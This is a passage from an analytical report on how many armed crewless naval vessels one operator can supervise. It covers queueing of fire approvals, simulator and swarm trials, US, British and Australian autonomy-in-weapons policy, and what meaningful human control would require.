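fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + queueing time + unnoticed time) + 1

If each vessel queues for 1 minute and the operator takes 2 minutes to notice that it needs attention, the result is 10 ÷ (1 + 1 + 2) + 1, or 3.5. Time the operator spends reorienting after turning to the vessel already counts as interaction time.

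The extended formula is still rough. Queues get longer as vessels are added, so a delay measured with four vessels will underestimate the delay with ten. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many vessels a particular operator can manage.

### Why an average can mislead

Neglect time depends on what the vessel is doing. In an invented example, a vessel crossing open water needs 1 minute of attention after every 60 minutes alone, which gives a fan-out of 61. Near a possible target, it needs 2 minutes of attention after every minute alone, which gives a fan-out of 1.5. If it spends 23 hours of the day in open water and one hour near targets, it takes up about 4% of an operator's time on average.

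Six such vessels would keep one operator busy for only about 26% of the day, but they would need four operators during an hour when all six met the same enemy flotilla. Vessels that sail together tend to run into trouble at the same time, so a navy should have enough operators on watch for the busiest hour.

Roboticists face the same problem with far less at stake. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots learning manual tasks would occupy one shared operator between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task, but cautions that these averages do not limit how many alerts could arrive at once or how long the waits could be. A vessel under attack cannot pause until the operator is free, as a laboratory robot can.

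### When approvals arrive faster than judgment

The same reasoning applies to requests for permission to fire. Suppose a group of vessels sends one request every 20 seconds and the operator needs 30 seconds to judge each. Three requests arrive every minute and he finishes two, so the queue grows by one a minute. After ten minutes, ten requests are waiting, and a new one will wait about five minutes. By then the target may be far from where the sensor last detected it.

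The navy has four ways to shorten this queue, which the operator cannot clear by working harder. The table applies each one to the example. The waiting times assume that requests arrive at random and vary in how long they take to judge.

| Choice | Effect in the example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| More operators | Average wait of about 39 seconds with two operators, 5 seconds with three | More people and consoles, and a rule for who takes which request |
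| Fewer requests | One operator is busy 70% of the time if software withholds just over half the requests | Some of the withheld requests may concern real threats |
| Group approvals | One operator is busy 75% of the time if he judges three boats together in 45 seconds | 15 seconds per boat instead of 30 |
| Delegation | Software engages targets that meet conditions set in advance | Nobody judges those targets one by one |

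Group approval works well for ordinary orders, which makes it tempting for orders to fire. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on military swarms, points out that sending a single command to many robots greatly reduces the interaction time for each. This does little harm when the command is to sail to a new patrol area. But an operator who approves firing at three boats together saves time by checking each one less carefully, and one of them may be a fishing boat. Group approval is easier to defend when the evidence applies to the whole group, for example when a sensor has tracked all three boats since they left a naval base together.

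If the navy chooses none of these, the operator can still keep the queue from growing by judging each request in less than 20 seconds. A person would still approve every shot, but with a third less time than the decision requires.

### Simulator studies

Cummings and Mitchell tested their formula on 12 people who each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air defences. Nine were military officers or in officer training, though none had flown a drone on operations. Each participant completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that forced a change of plan and one with 13. Each used one of four decision aids, with three people per aid. The aids ranged from a table of text to software that armed and fired automatically unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

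Including the waiting times reduced the predicted capacity by 36% to 67% in the busier session. The 36% reduction was for the most automated aid, so giving the software control of firing did not eliminate the problem. Needs that the operator had not noticed accounted for 63% of the waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one.

One aid looked for periods when several aircraft would need attention at once and recommended changes to the schedule. People who used it became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft and could not effectively control the four they had. Three people are too few to condemn this kind of aid, but the result is a good reason to test whether a planning tool distracts operators from the vessels it is supposed to help them supervise.

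Other studies have produced very different numbers. Cummings and Mitchell found earlier simulations in which one person controlled from 1 to 12 aircraft, or 1 to 8 ground vehicles. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a simulated search by Olsen and Wood in which the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out of only 2.30 in a search-and-rescue task for robots that could plan, and 1.66 for robots that could not.

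Differences in the tasks and in what the researchers counted probably explain much of this spread. *FleetScape* (2026) uses fan-out to choose fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones for a study of inspection work. Its calculation allows about 38 seconds for taking manual control, including 5 seconds to regain awareness, but leaves out the time drones spend waiting for the operator or needing help the operator hasn't noticed. This is reasonable for choosing which fleet sizes to test, but would be too optimistic for deciding how many armed vessels to assign to one sailor.

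A naval operator may also have to supervise several kinds of vehicle at once, contrary to the assumption that they are identical. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a simulator in which one person directs aircraft, surface vessels and underwater vehicles while protecting an asset from several enemies. This task is closer to a strike group's work than a search with identical robots is, though simulated enemies are easier to recognise than real ones.

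### DARPA's swarm trials

The most ambitious field test came from OFFSET, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA to develop swarms of small ground robots and drones for urban combat. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude emphatically in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. Their evidence comes from the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, where one "swarm commander" at a time directed the robots through a virtual reality headset.

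The commander loaded a mission plan that the team had written beforehand and adjusted it with orders such as surveying a building, rather than steering each robot. Software could choose which robots would carry out the orders. Adams compared the commander's role to a quarterback choosing a play, according to Oregon State University. In terms of fan-out, the robots had long neglect times, and the commander could direct many of them in one interaction.

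The researchers estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from his heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and from the noise in the room. Across 12 shifts, about 3% of the usable estimates (377 of 12,181) were above the overload threshold. IEEE Spectrum reported this as people feeling overwhelmed "only for brief periods of time".

The commander's workload was much heavier than average for 35 minutes on 16 November, when the team tried to keep as many robots as possible moving while distinguished visitors watched. He was overloaded in 70 of the 432 estimates from that period, or 16%. His longest continuous overload came soon afterwards and lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, as he tried to work out how many robots were still active and which drones needed new batteries. The slower missile in the earlier time budget could cross the horizon and hit the ship in less than half that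 time.

The workload estimates are also uncertain. The team could not fit an eye tracker under the headset, so it took visual workload from a model of a different task. One of the two commanders considered vision the largest part of his workload. The noise meter kept failing, and the team filled the gaps with random values based on its good readings. Stress appears to have raised the estimates of physical effort, so those may be too high. Because of rain, four of the 12 shifts took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated robots.

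Both commanders were developers of the system who had been on the project since 2017 and used its interface for several hours a week. A newly trained sailor would probably find the same job harder.

The trials' biggest limitation as evidence about weapons is that the robots identified people and hazards by reading printed markers, which software matched to labels such as enemy or non-combatant. The exercise therefore left out most of the identification work that went wrong in the engagements in the Gulf and the Red Sea. The trials provide good evidence that one expert can move a hundred robots around a mock town, but almost none that he could judge a hundred targets.

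### Naval demonstrations

In a demonstration organised by the Pentagon's Joint Staff, one operator directed three Devil Ray speedboats, made by the American firm MARTAC, to swarm a target. MarineLink calls this a key milestone. It describes the operator as "either in-the-loop or on-the-loop", so it is unclear whether the operator chose the target or only watched the boats engage it. The article gives no figures for the operator's workload, mistakes or waiting time between requests.

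Three boats is within the range of the simulator studies, so the claim is believable. It would be more useful to know what happens when two boats need the operator's attention at once, or whether he would notice a civilian boat near the target. Organisers who want a demonstration to succeed are unlikely to include either problem.

None of this evidence comes from a fully independent test of an armed naval system. The only evidence for MARTAC's boats is a public demonstration. Adams and colleagues measured their own team's system, though they published enough detail for others to find its weaknesses. Cummings and Mitchell were university researchers using a simulator developed for the purpose, with support from Boeing and the Office of Naval Research. The Navy's operational testers could run an independent test by giving ordinary sailors a group of armed vessels, adding targets that look alike,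 and increasing the number of vessels until the sailors' decisions get worse.

### Who the operators are

The Navy created an enlisted career field, or rating, called Robotics Warfare Specialist in February 2024. It covers operators, maintainers and managers of robotic systems in the air, on land, on the water and underwater (EIN Presswire, *Navy Pins First Robotics Warfare Specialist*). The Navy first looked for active-duty sailors at paygrades E-4 to E-9 who already held robotics qualifications or had served in unmanned vehicle divisions. It expected the first group to be "small and selective" (Correll, 2024, *Navy introduces new robotics warfare rating*).

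Starting with experienced sailors was sensible, but it does not show how the Navy will train people who have never worked with a crewless vessel. The breadth of the rating could also be a problem, because sailors may move between very different machines. Someone who is good at maintaining an underwater vehicle may have had little practice telling a patrol boat from a trawler.

Chimera Detachment Alpha, set up in January 2026, operates the Navy's medium-sized crewless vessels, including *Seahawk* and *Ranger*. Military Times' *Navy unmanned vessel operators are now earning specialized badges* (2026) reports that the detachment's sailors can earn the Craftmaster badge, which the Navy created for people in charge of small craft such as tugs. They qualify partly because they still go aboard the vessels to take them in and out of port. The Navy expects future vessels to enter and leave port by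 themselves and is developing a separate qualification for their operators.

Officers have a separate path, and the first two completed a 12-month tour with a crewless-vessel squadron in March 2026, according to *First SWO U Officers set to bring unmanned expertise to the Fleet*, a Navy release on DVIDS. They will alternate between crewed warships and crewless units. This should help them better understand what a tactical action officer needs from a remote vessel, although their skills with one kind of ship may fade while they work with the other.

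In September 2026, the Navy announced a centre in Virginia that will train sailors on robotic systems and test the systems with poor communications and simulated threats. Ceder (2026, *US Navy stands up hub to prepare unmanned systems for combat*) reports that the centre will also write guidelines for how commanders plan missions and set limits on what the systems may do. Those guidelines could affect how many requests reach an operator.

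The US Army has gone further by making this work a separate job. Military Times' *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare* (2026) describes a 19-week course for warrant officers, who build drones that can navigate without GPS or radio. The Army did not want special forces soldiers to have to master another complex skill. A warship with a small crew faces the same choice, since a watchstander who supervises crewless vessels as a side task has less attention for his own ship.

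### Career fields under Project Agincourt

Project Agincourt is the Pentagon's one-year effort to prepare the planned Autonomous Warfare Command. When Hegseth announced the command in September, he also promised new occupational specialties and career paths, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Owen West, who had been running the Defense Innovation Unit, leads the project with Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL.

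Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that the project was due to direct the services on robotics career fields and ratings by 4 December and to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. The command is supposed to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027.

The command's powers are less settled than its timetable. The president can create it under existing law, but the budget and acquisition powers Hegseth wants may need legislation, according to National Law Review. A Senate defence bill would authorise a similar command with dedicated career fields. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also create its own component command. The Navy already has a robotics rating, so the new direction may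 affect it less than it affects a service starting from nothing.

West and Strasiser wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. The competitions and exercises could produce the missing evidence on how many vessels one operator can supervise, if the organisers measure the operators as well as the machines. A contest that rewards the most vessels per operator, without counting wrong approvals and missed requests, would favour systems that make approval quick.

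### The people left out of the count

"One operator" usually means one person at the controls of a system that needs other people too. During the OFFSET trials, other people watched for safety hazards, ran the computer that passed orders to the robots and changed drone batteries that lasted 10 to 20 minutes. Someone also walked through the launch area to reactivate drones that the simulated enemy had disabled. The commander could concentrate on the swarm because his colleagues did this work.

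Crewless vessels need technicians to repair engines, sensors and radios, and armed ones also need people to load and inspect the weapons. Analysts may have to study the video and radar data before an operator can judge a target. Ceder reports that Admiral Caudle listed networks, logistics, maintenance and software among the things a trained sailor needs to turn a robotic system into combat power.

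Suppose, with invented figures, that one operator supervises six vessels with help from two analysts, and that the navy staffs all three positions around the clock in four watch sections. Those positions require 12 people. Six technicians bring the total to 18, or three people per vessel, although only one operator is on duty at a time.

As MarineLink points out, each of these people needs a bunk, food and administrative support if they work from a warship, and that support requires still more people. Moving the analysts ashore would free some bunks, but the operator would depend on a communications link to reach them. Leaving them out altogether would save the most space, but the operator would have to do their work within the same 30 seconds he needs to judge each request.

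## What national rules require of operators and commanders

American policy mostly places duties on the people who design, test and approve a weapon and who train its crew. It does not set out what an operator must check when he has 30 seconds to judge each request to fire. The main document is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a version from November 2012.

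### What designers, testers and trainers must do

In both versions, the central rule is that the services must design weapons with autonomous functions so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A console could meet this requirement even if a tired crew approved every request without looking, because the rule concerns what the design allows. A separate rule requires the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and their rules of engagement, the orders that define when a force may fire.

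The directive applies whether or not a weapon uses AI. When the Pentagon reissued it, an official said that some autonomous weapons would have no AI (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). A gun that follows a fixed program, such as Phalanx, must therefore meet the same standard as a vessel with a trained neural network.

The directive requires the operator's interface to be readily understandable to trained operators, give transparent feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. To make the interface understandable, the 2023 text suggests showing clearly which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. Better feedback might have helped in the second Patriot shootdown and aboard the *Gettysburg*, where operators were unaware of a weapon's mode or a sensor's fault.

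The services must also certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgment. They must periodically review training and tactics so that crews understand the weapon's limits in realistic conditions, including limits an enemy might exploit. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) presents these duties as support for a human decision about using the weapon. The directive does not set a number of training hours or require practice with failures, so a service could comply with a course much like the rote drills that Hawley criticised.

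Testers must try the weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures, and look for unexpected behaviour. They must test again when engineers change the software after operational testing. These duties apply to every purchasing route, including faster ones.

The directive sets no minimum thresholds for risk or reliability, however, and only gives the Pentagon's research chief the job of overseeing work on them. In 2012 the Department of Defense wrote that testing and training would "ensure" that weapons worked as intended, while in 2023 it asked for "sufficient confidence". The newer wording is more realistic, since even 300 trials without a mistake leave room for an error rate of about 1%. The glossary now adds that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels, not refusing to engage anything, but somebody still has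 to decide how many mistaken engagements are acceptable.

A Government Accountability Office (GAO) survey suggests that practice can be looser than policy. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the GAO questioned ten officials, each from a different military AI project. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's guidelines for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The guidelines come from a 2021 memo and are not binding, but the directive separately requires monitoring for autonomous weapons. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage or were not weapons, so it cannot show how well the Navy's weapons comply. The office that teaches the guidelines had filled only three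 of its ten posts by February 2026, which makes improvement less likely.

### When communications fail

The 2012 directive explicitly required engineers to design semi-autonomous weapons aboard crewless vessels so that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapons would not select and engage any target that an authorised person had not already selected. A weapon that broke this rule needed senior review, but the Pentagon's leaders could still approve it.

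The 2023 version omits this sentence. It lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure that designers must guard against, but does not specify what a vessel should do if it loses its link.

Two other provisions fill much of the gap. First, a weapon must complete its engagement within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or obtain further input from the operator. A vessel with no link cannot obtain that input, so it must stop. The 2012 text limited only the time. Second, the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still limits it to targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

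Suppose an operator assigns a boat to attack a particular flotilla inside a marked area within 20 minutes, and the link fails after five. The boat may continue for the remaining 15 minutes while the flotilla stays in the area, but must break off if the flotilla leaves. If its software is meant to look for other ships of the same type instead of breaking off, the boat has an autonomous mode, and the Navy will normally need senior approval before developing that mode.

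An engineer can derive most of the old rule this way, but the old sentence was easier to test and dealt more directly with faults. The 2023 exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on whether they have a mode in which they are "intended" to act autonomously, and a software error that picks a new target after the link drops is not intended. The next version should restore the sentence, since there are more crewless vessels now than when the Pentagon removed it.

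### Which weapons skip senior review

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before fielding, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the under secretary for research and engineering. They check, among other things, that people can exercise judgment over the weapon, that it stays within limits of time and area, that its design accounts for risks to anything that is not a target, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

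Formal development generally begins after the preliminary design review, so early research does not need this approval. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding. The Navy could therefore let a crewless vessel choose targets in an exercise before the second approval. Calling an armed deployment with a carrier an experiment would be much harder to justify, because the definition of fielding includes putting prototypes into operational use.

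The directive exempts four kinds of weapon:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to act autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, or installations with people in them, against sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed crewless vehicles and vessels
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as some electronic jammers do

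The wording for crewed ships is fairly narrow. The weapon must be for "local defense", intended to intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks", and it must engage materiel (equipment) rather than people. The 2012 text also required the defence to be on board. The 2023 text allows "onboard and/or networked defense", so a supervised missile launcher on a crewless escort can now qualify by defending the destroyer beside it.

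The exemption for crewless vessels is new, and its wording is broader than that of the exemption for crewed ships. It also requires an operator who can step in and a materiel target, but it mentions neither local defence nor time-critical attacks. A supervised gun could apparently engage a slow boat some distance away, even when a person had ample time to decide. It seems odd that the exemption for crewless vessels is the broader one, because only crewed ships have lives aboard to protect. Officials may apply the stricter limits to both exemptions, but the text does not require them to.

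Limiting the exemption to "materiel" targets also protects people less than it might appear to. The 2012 exemption expressly ruled out selecting humans as targets. A crewed patrol boat is materiel, so a weapon can select the boat and kill the crew. A navy could plausibly claim the exemption for a supervised automatic gun that defends a crewless vessel by firing at boats trying to capture it.

The table applies the rules to a close-in gun, a remotely authorised missile and a vessel that selects its own targets.

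| Case | Class of weapon | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode aboard a destroyer, firing at an incoming missile | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| The same gun defending a deployed crewless vessel, with a remote operator able to stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No; the 2012 text would have required it |
| A missile on a crewless vessel, fired at a boat that an operator ashore has selected | Semi-autonomous | No, if it has no autonomous mode |
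| A crewless vessel that searches an area and attacks ships matching a description | Autonomous | Yes, before development and before fielding |

Both guns qualify because an operator supervises them, but the directive sets no minimum time for the operator to intervene. The exemption for crewless vessels also does not expressly require the gun to suspend automatic fire when its link fails.

The missile qualifies because a person selected the target. That is harder to claim if the missile finds its target after launch, the track is five minutes old, and there are many fishing boats in the area. The directive does not cover munitions that an operator guides manually, and it lists laser guidance as an example. A missile like the ones the Saildrone fired could therefore fall outside the directive if someone holds a laser spot on the target, but be covered if it uses its own radar.

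The hunting vessel needs senior review even if an operator watches it and can veto each attack, because supervised weapons are exempt only when used for defence. After approval, it also needs a new review if the environment or expected targets differ substantially from those it was approved for, as they might if the Navy tests it in the open ocean and then wants to use it in a crowded strait.

Weapons exempt from the senior review must still meet the rules on human judgment, interfaces, training, testing and law. When the need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for other weapons. Breaking Defense reported that experts saw the 2023 text, which grew from 15 pages to 24, as a clearer guide to the process with no major new limits. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly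 declined to name weapons that had gone through the process, so its strictness in practice is difficult to judge.

### Why "appropriate" has no fixed level

American officials have defended the open wording as deliberate. In a 2018 paper for the weapons talks in Geneva, the United States argued that the right amount of human judgment varies between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. It also argued that computers perform some of those functions better than people.

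The earlier time budget supports part of this argument, because no single minimum decision time would suit both a fast missile and a distant aircraft. A rule that gave every operator at least 20 seconds to decide would prevent a ship from stopping an 800-metre-per-second missile that appears on the horizon. A minimum short enough for that missile would be far too short for an unidentified aircraft 47 miles away, which might be an airliner.

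Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons, and noted that it revised the 2012 policy without radically changing it. Campaigners want a stronger standard, meaningful human control. The secrecy of the reviews strengthens their objection. A flexible standard depends on the people who apply it, who here are senior officials of the department that wants the weapon, and outsiders cannot see what those officials accepted as appropriate.

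The American argument shows that one number cannot govern all weapons, but the Pentagon could still set a number for each. It could require every programme to record how long operators will have, what evidence they will see and how they can stop an engagement, and then to test whether ordinary crews can work within those limits. HSI specialists already collect much of this in their task analyses.

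Officials often describe the policy as stricter than it is. In 2021 an Army colonel in charge of requirements at the Pentagon's counter-drone office said that policy required a human within the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* replied that he was "simply wrong". That analysis concerned the 2012 text, but the 2023 version has no such requirement either, and it sets out how to approve weapons that select targets without further human input.

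In June 2026, a Pentagon official made the same claim, telling NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". This is accurate if it means that a person decides to activate the weapon, but not if it means that a person approves each target. Crews need to know which is meant, because an operator who believes that policy guarantees another human check has less reason to make his own.

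### Legal review and the commander's responsibility

Lawyers review a weapon before a military uses it. Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires the treaty's parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Britain and Australia are parties. The United States is not, but it conducts similar reviews under its own policy.

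Reviewers ask whether a specific treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. The answers for an ordinary shell depend mostly on its physical properties, but for a vessel that selects its own targets they also depend on how well the software distinguishes warships from trawlers, and in what traffic conditions. A lawyer therefore needs test results from the waters where the navy intends to use the weapon, and the approval should name those waters.

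The directive requires the services to arrange a legal review when they buy or modify any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, including those exempt from senior review. Under the 2012 text, an urgent waiver could not remove the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits this rule but applies only to senior review, so the services' separate duty appears to remain in force after a waiver.

The Pentagon has since pressed for faster legal reviews of counter-drone weapons. A memo Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 sets a target of 10 days once lawyers have the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that he later issued a corrected copy. According to the department's release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer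 as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the services also share completed reviews, and approving officials must treat delay as an operational risk.

Ten days may be enough to review a familiar gun on a new mount, but it is short for software that chooses its own targets, unless testers have already measured its errors. The ten days start only when the lawyers have the necessary information, so the quality of these reviews will depend on whether the lawyers insist on such measurements first. Sharing reviews avoids duplicate work, but a review for a desert base may not cover what matters on a ship near an air route.

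A lawful weapon can still be used unlawfully, and the rules on its use bind the people who use it. A commander must direct attacks only at military targets, take feasible precautions, and refrain from an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A captain who activates an automatic rule makes these judgments in advance. Lawyers would ask what he knew or could reasonably have found out at the time, such as whether the rule suited the local air traffic and whether a sensor was faulty.

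The doctrine of command responsibility makes a commander liable for crimes by subordinates if he knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. Software cannot commit a crime, so the doctrine does not fit an attack initiated by a vessel's software. Prosecutors would have to examine the commander's own decision to send and activate the vessel. An honest mistake is generally not a war crime, even if more care would have prevented it, though a navy can still discipline the officer.

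The directive also requires commanders to use a weapon in ways consistent with its design, testing, operator training and approval. A commander who sends a vessel somewhere it was never tested breaks this rule even if nothing goes wrong. The rule also protects commanders who stay within the tested limits, but only if someone has told them what those limits are.

### The changes of 2026

The directive predates the present administration's effort to adopt AI quickly. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic in February and March 2026, after the company refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

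In April the military revised its joint targeting doctrine, the procedures by which commanders decide what to attack. The Pentagon has not published the doctrine, and the public knows of its contents only through Bloomberg's account, carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future describes systems in which AI initiates an action while a human monitors, and suggests that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". The document also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

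The chapter describes a possible future and does not authorise any weapon. A system that initiated attacks on enemy ships while an operator watched would be operator-supervised. Because it would not be defensive, it would still need senior review under the current directive. Under the doctrine, commanders remain responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area, whatever automated tools they use.

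A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human stays in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Phalanx does both in automatic mode, but the official may not have counted its program as AI. In that case, the assurance does not rule out extensive automatic fire.

President Trump then ordered an update to the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the secretary of war 90 days to issue it and requires a review every year after that. The update must ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. The memorandum also calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It does not mention the present standard of appropriate levels of human judgment, so it does not require the update to keep or remove that standard.

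It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. An operator can do both after a weapon has begun to act, so this condition is weaker than requiring approval before each shot. It is still hard to meet for a crewless vessel, since nobody can monitor or correct a vessel that is out of contact.

The deadline passed on 3 September. The Pentagon appears to have published no updated directive by early December 2026, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, so some new guidance may exist but be unpublished.

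CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon's rewrite of the directive should treat the whole chain from sensor to shot, including the software operators rely on before they fire, as a weapon system in its own right. The current directive covers only weapon systems, so a program that only identifies and ranks contacts could fall outside it if the Navy buys the program separately from any weapon. Yet such a program can largely determine what a tactical action officer approves. Bringing it under the interface and testing rules would be worthwhile, even if the senior officials did not review every version.

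Congress may also set limits. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in June, in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the Senate's annual defence bill to ensure that humans retain authority over lethal force. Negotiators were still working on the final bill in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. A statute would be harder to change than the directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite by itself. The statute's effect on operators would depend on whether "authority" meant approving each target or only activating the weapon.

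### Britain and Australia

British policy uses stronger words. The Ministry of Defence's position is meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional military education. The ministry's detailed rules on AI, Joint Service Publication 936 of November 2024, refer to appropriate human oversight.

British policy differs less from American policy than the word "control" suggests. In its 2022 policy on AI, the British ministry said that human involvement could mean supervising a weapon in real time or setting the limits within which it operates. A captain who writes a narrow automatic rule and lets the ship apply it could satisfy the second description. "Context-appropriate" also leaves British officials nearly as much room as "appropriate" leaves American officials. The British wording is still more useful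 to a critic, who can ask whether the person setting the limits really controlled the result.

Australia has not adopted a phrase of this kind. In a 2019 paper for the Geneva talks, it described a layered system of control that includes legal review, design, testing, training, rules of engagement and command. This approach looks beyond the last few seconds before firing, but a government can point to all the layers without establishing that the operator could have recognised a mistake. The Cove describes Australia's position as permissive and close to that of its American and British allies. Australia did not join the 42 states that called for meaningful human control in September 2025.

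There is very little evidence that either country changed its policy in 2026. *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, a Russian news item from 72news.ru, includes one line saying the Financial Times had learned that Britain might allow AI to choose targets in war. This secondhand line does not show that Britain has decided to do so, or whether a person would still approve the targets.

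All three countries' policies can accommodate a close-in gun in automatic mode if a crew has set it up properly and supervises it. The policies are more likely to differ on a crewless vessel that hunts ships with no link to its operators. An American programme would need approval from senior officials, while a British one would have to show that limits set hours earlier still amounted to meaningful control.

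## What meaningful human control would require

Britain's standard of meaningful human control began as a demand from critics of government policy. Article 36, a British campaign group, used the phrase in a 2013 paper on the government's approach to autonomous weapons and wanted ministers to commit to such control over every individual attack. Diplomats soon took up the phrase in Geneva, at talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Governments could easily support it because nobody had settled what "meaningful" meant.

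In 2016 Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, writing for Article 36, thought most people would reject both a machine that applies force without any human control and a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts him, without understanding what is going on. To rule out both, they asked for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, time for a person to judge and intervene, and a way to hold people accountable. An engineer could use this list as a checklist, but it does not specify how much of each item is enough.

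Some older naval weapons would fail a strict version of the list. In 1943 German submarines began firing torpedoes that homed on propeller noise, and the crews had to dive and keep quiet so the torpedoes would not turn back towards them. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre argued in 2015 that discussion of the standard should start from how people control existing weapons. This approach guards against banning ordinary missiles by accident, but it can make today's practice look good enough because it is familiar.

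### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, gave "meaningful human control" a theoretical basis in 2018. They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, in which a person controls an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. A sleepwalker lacks this control because he would step into the road whether or not a car was coming.

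Their first condition, tracking, requires the whole system of people, machines and procedures to respond to the relevant reasons of the humans who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Testers can check this by changing one fact at a time. For example, if a commander would never fire on a trawler, testers can replace a patrol boat with a trawler in a simulation and see whether the recommendation to fire disappears.

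The other condition, tracing, requires that an investigator be able to trace what the system did to at least one person who helped to design or use it. That person must understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and must recognise that they may rightly be held responsible. The condition is not met if an engineer understands the software but the officer who accepts responsibility does not.

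The table turns both conditions into questions about a weapon.

| | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Can the system wait or ask for help when the facts no longer fit the commander's reasons? | Did the responsible person have time to think, either before the shot or when setting the limits? |
| Information | Can the sensors detect the facts that would make the commander hold fire? | Did that person know how old the evidence was and where it came from? |
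| Understanding | Does the software use those facts in its recommendation? | Did that person know how the software can go wrong in these waters? |
| Power to stop | Does an order to hold fire reach the weapon in time? | Did that person have the authority and the controls to give the order? |

### One engagement from a crewless vessel

In a hypothetical example, a drone's camera identifies an enemy patrol boat leaving its base. The drone turns away for four minutes, then its radar detects a boat of the right size. Software joins the two sightings into one track, labels it hostile and recommends firing a missile from a nearby crewless vessel. The tactical action officer (TAO) of a distant destroyer has 90 seconds before the boat can fire on the crewless vessel.

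At 30 knots, the patrol boat could have travelled up to 3.7 kilometres in any direction during those four minutes, so it could be anywhere in a circle of 43 square kilometres. At a density of one fishing boat per 10 square kilometres, that area also holds about four fishing boats. If one of them is about as large and fast as the patrol boat, the software cannot reliably tell the two apart, and the "hostile" label has about an even chance of being on the wrong boat.

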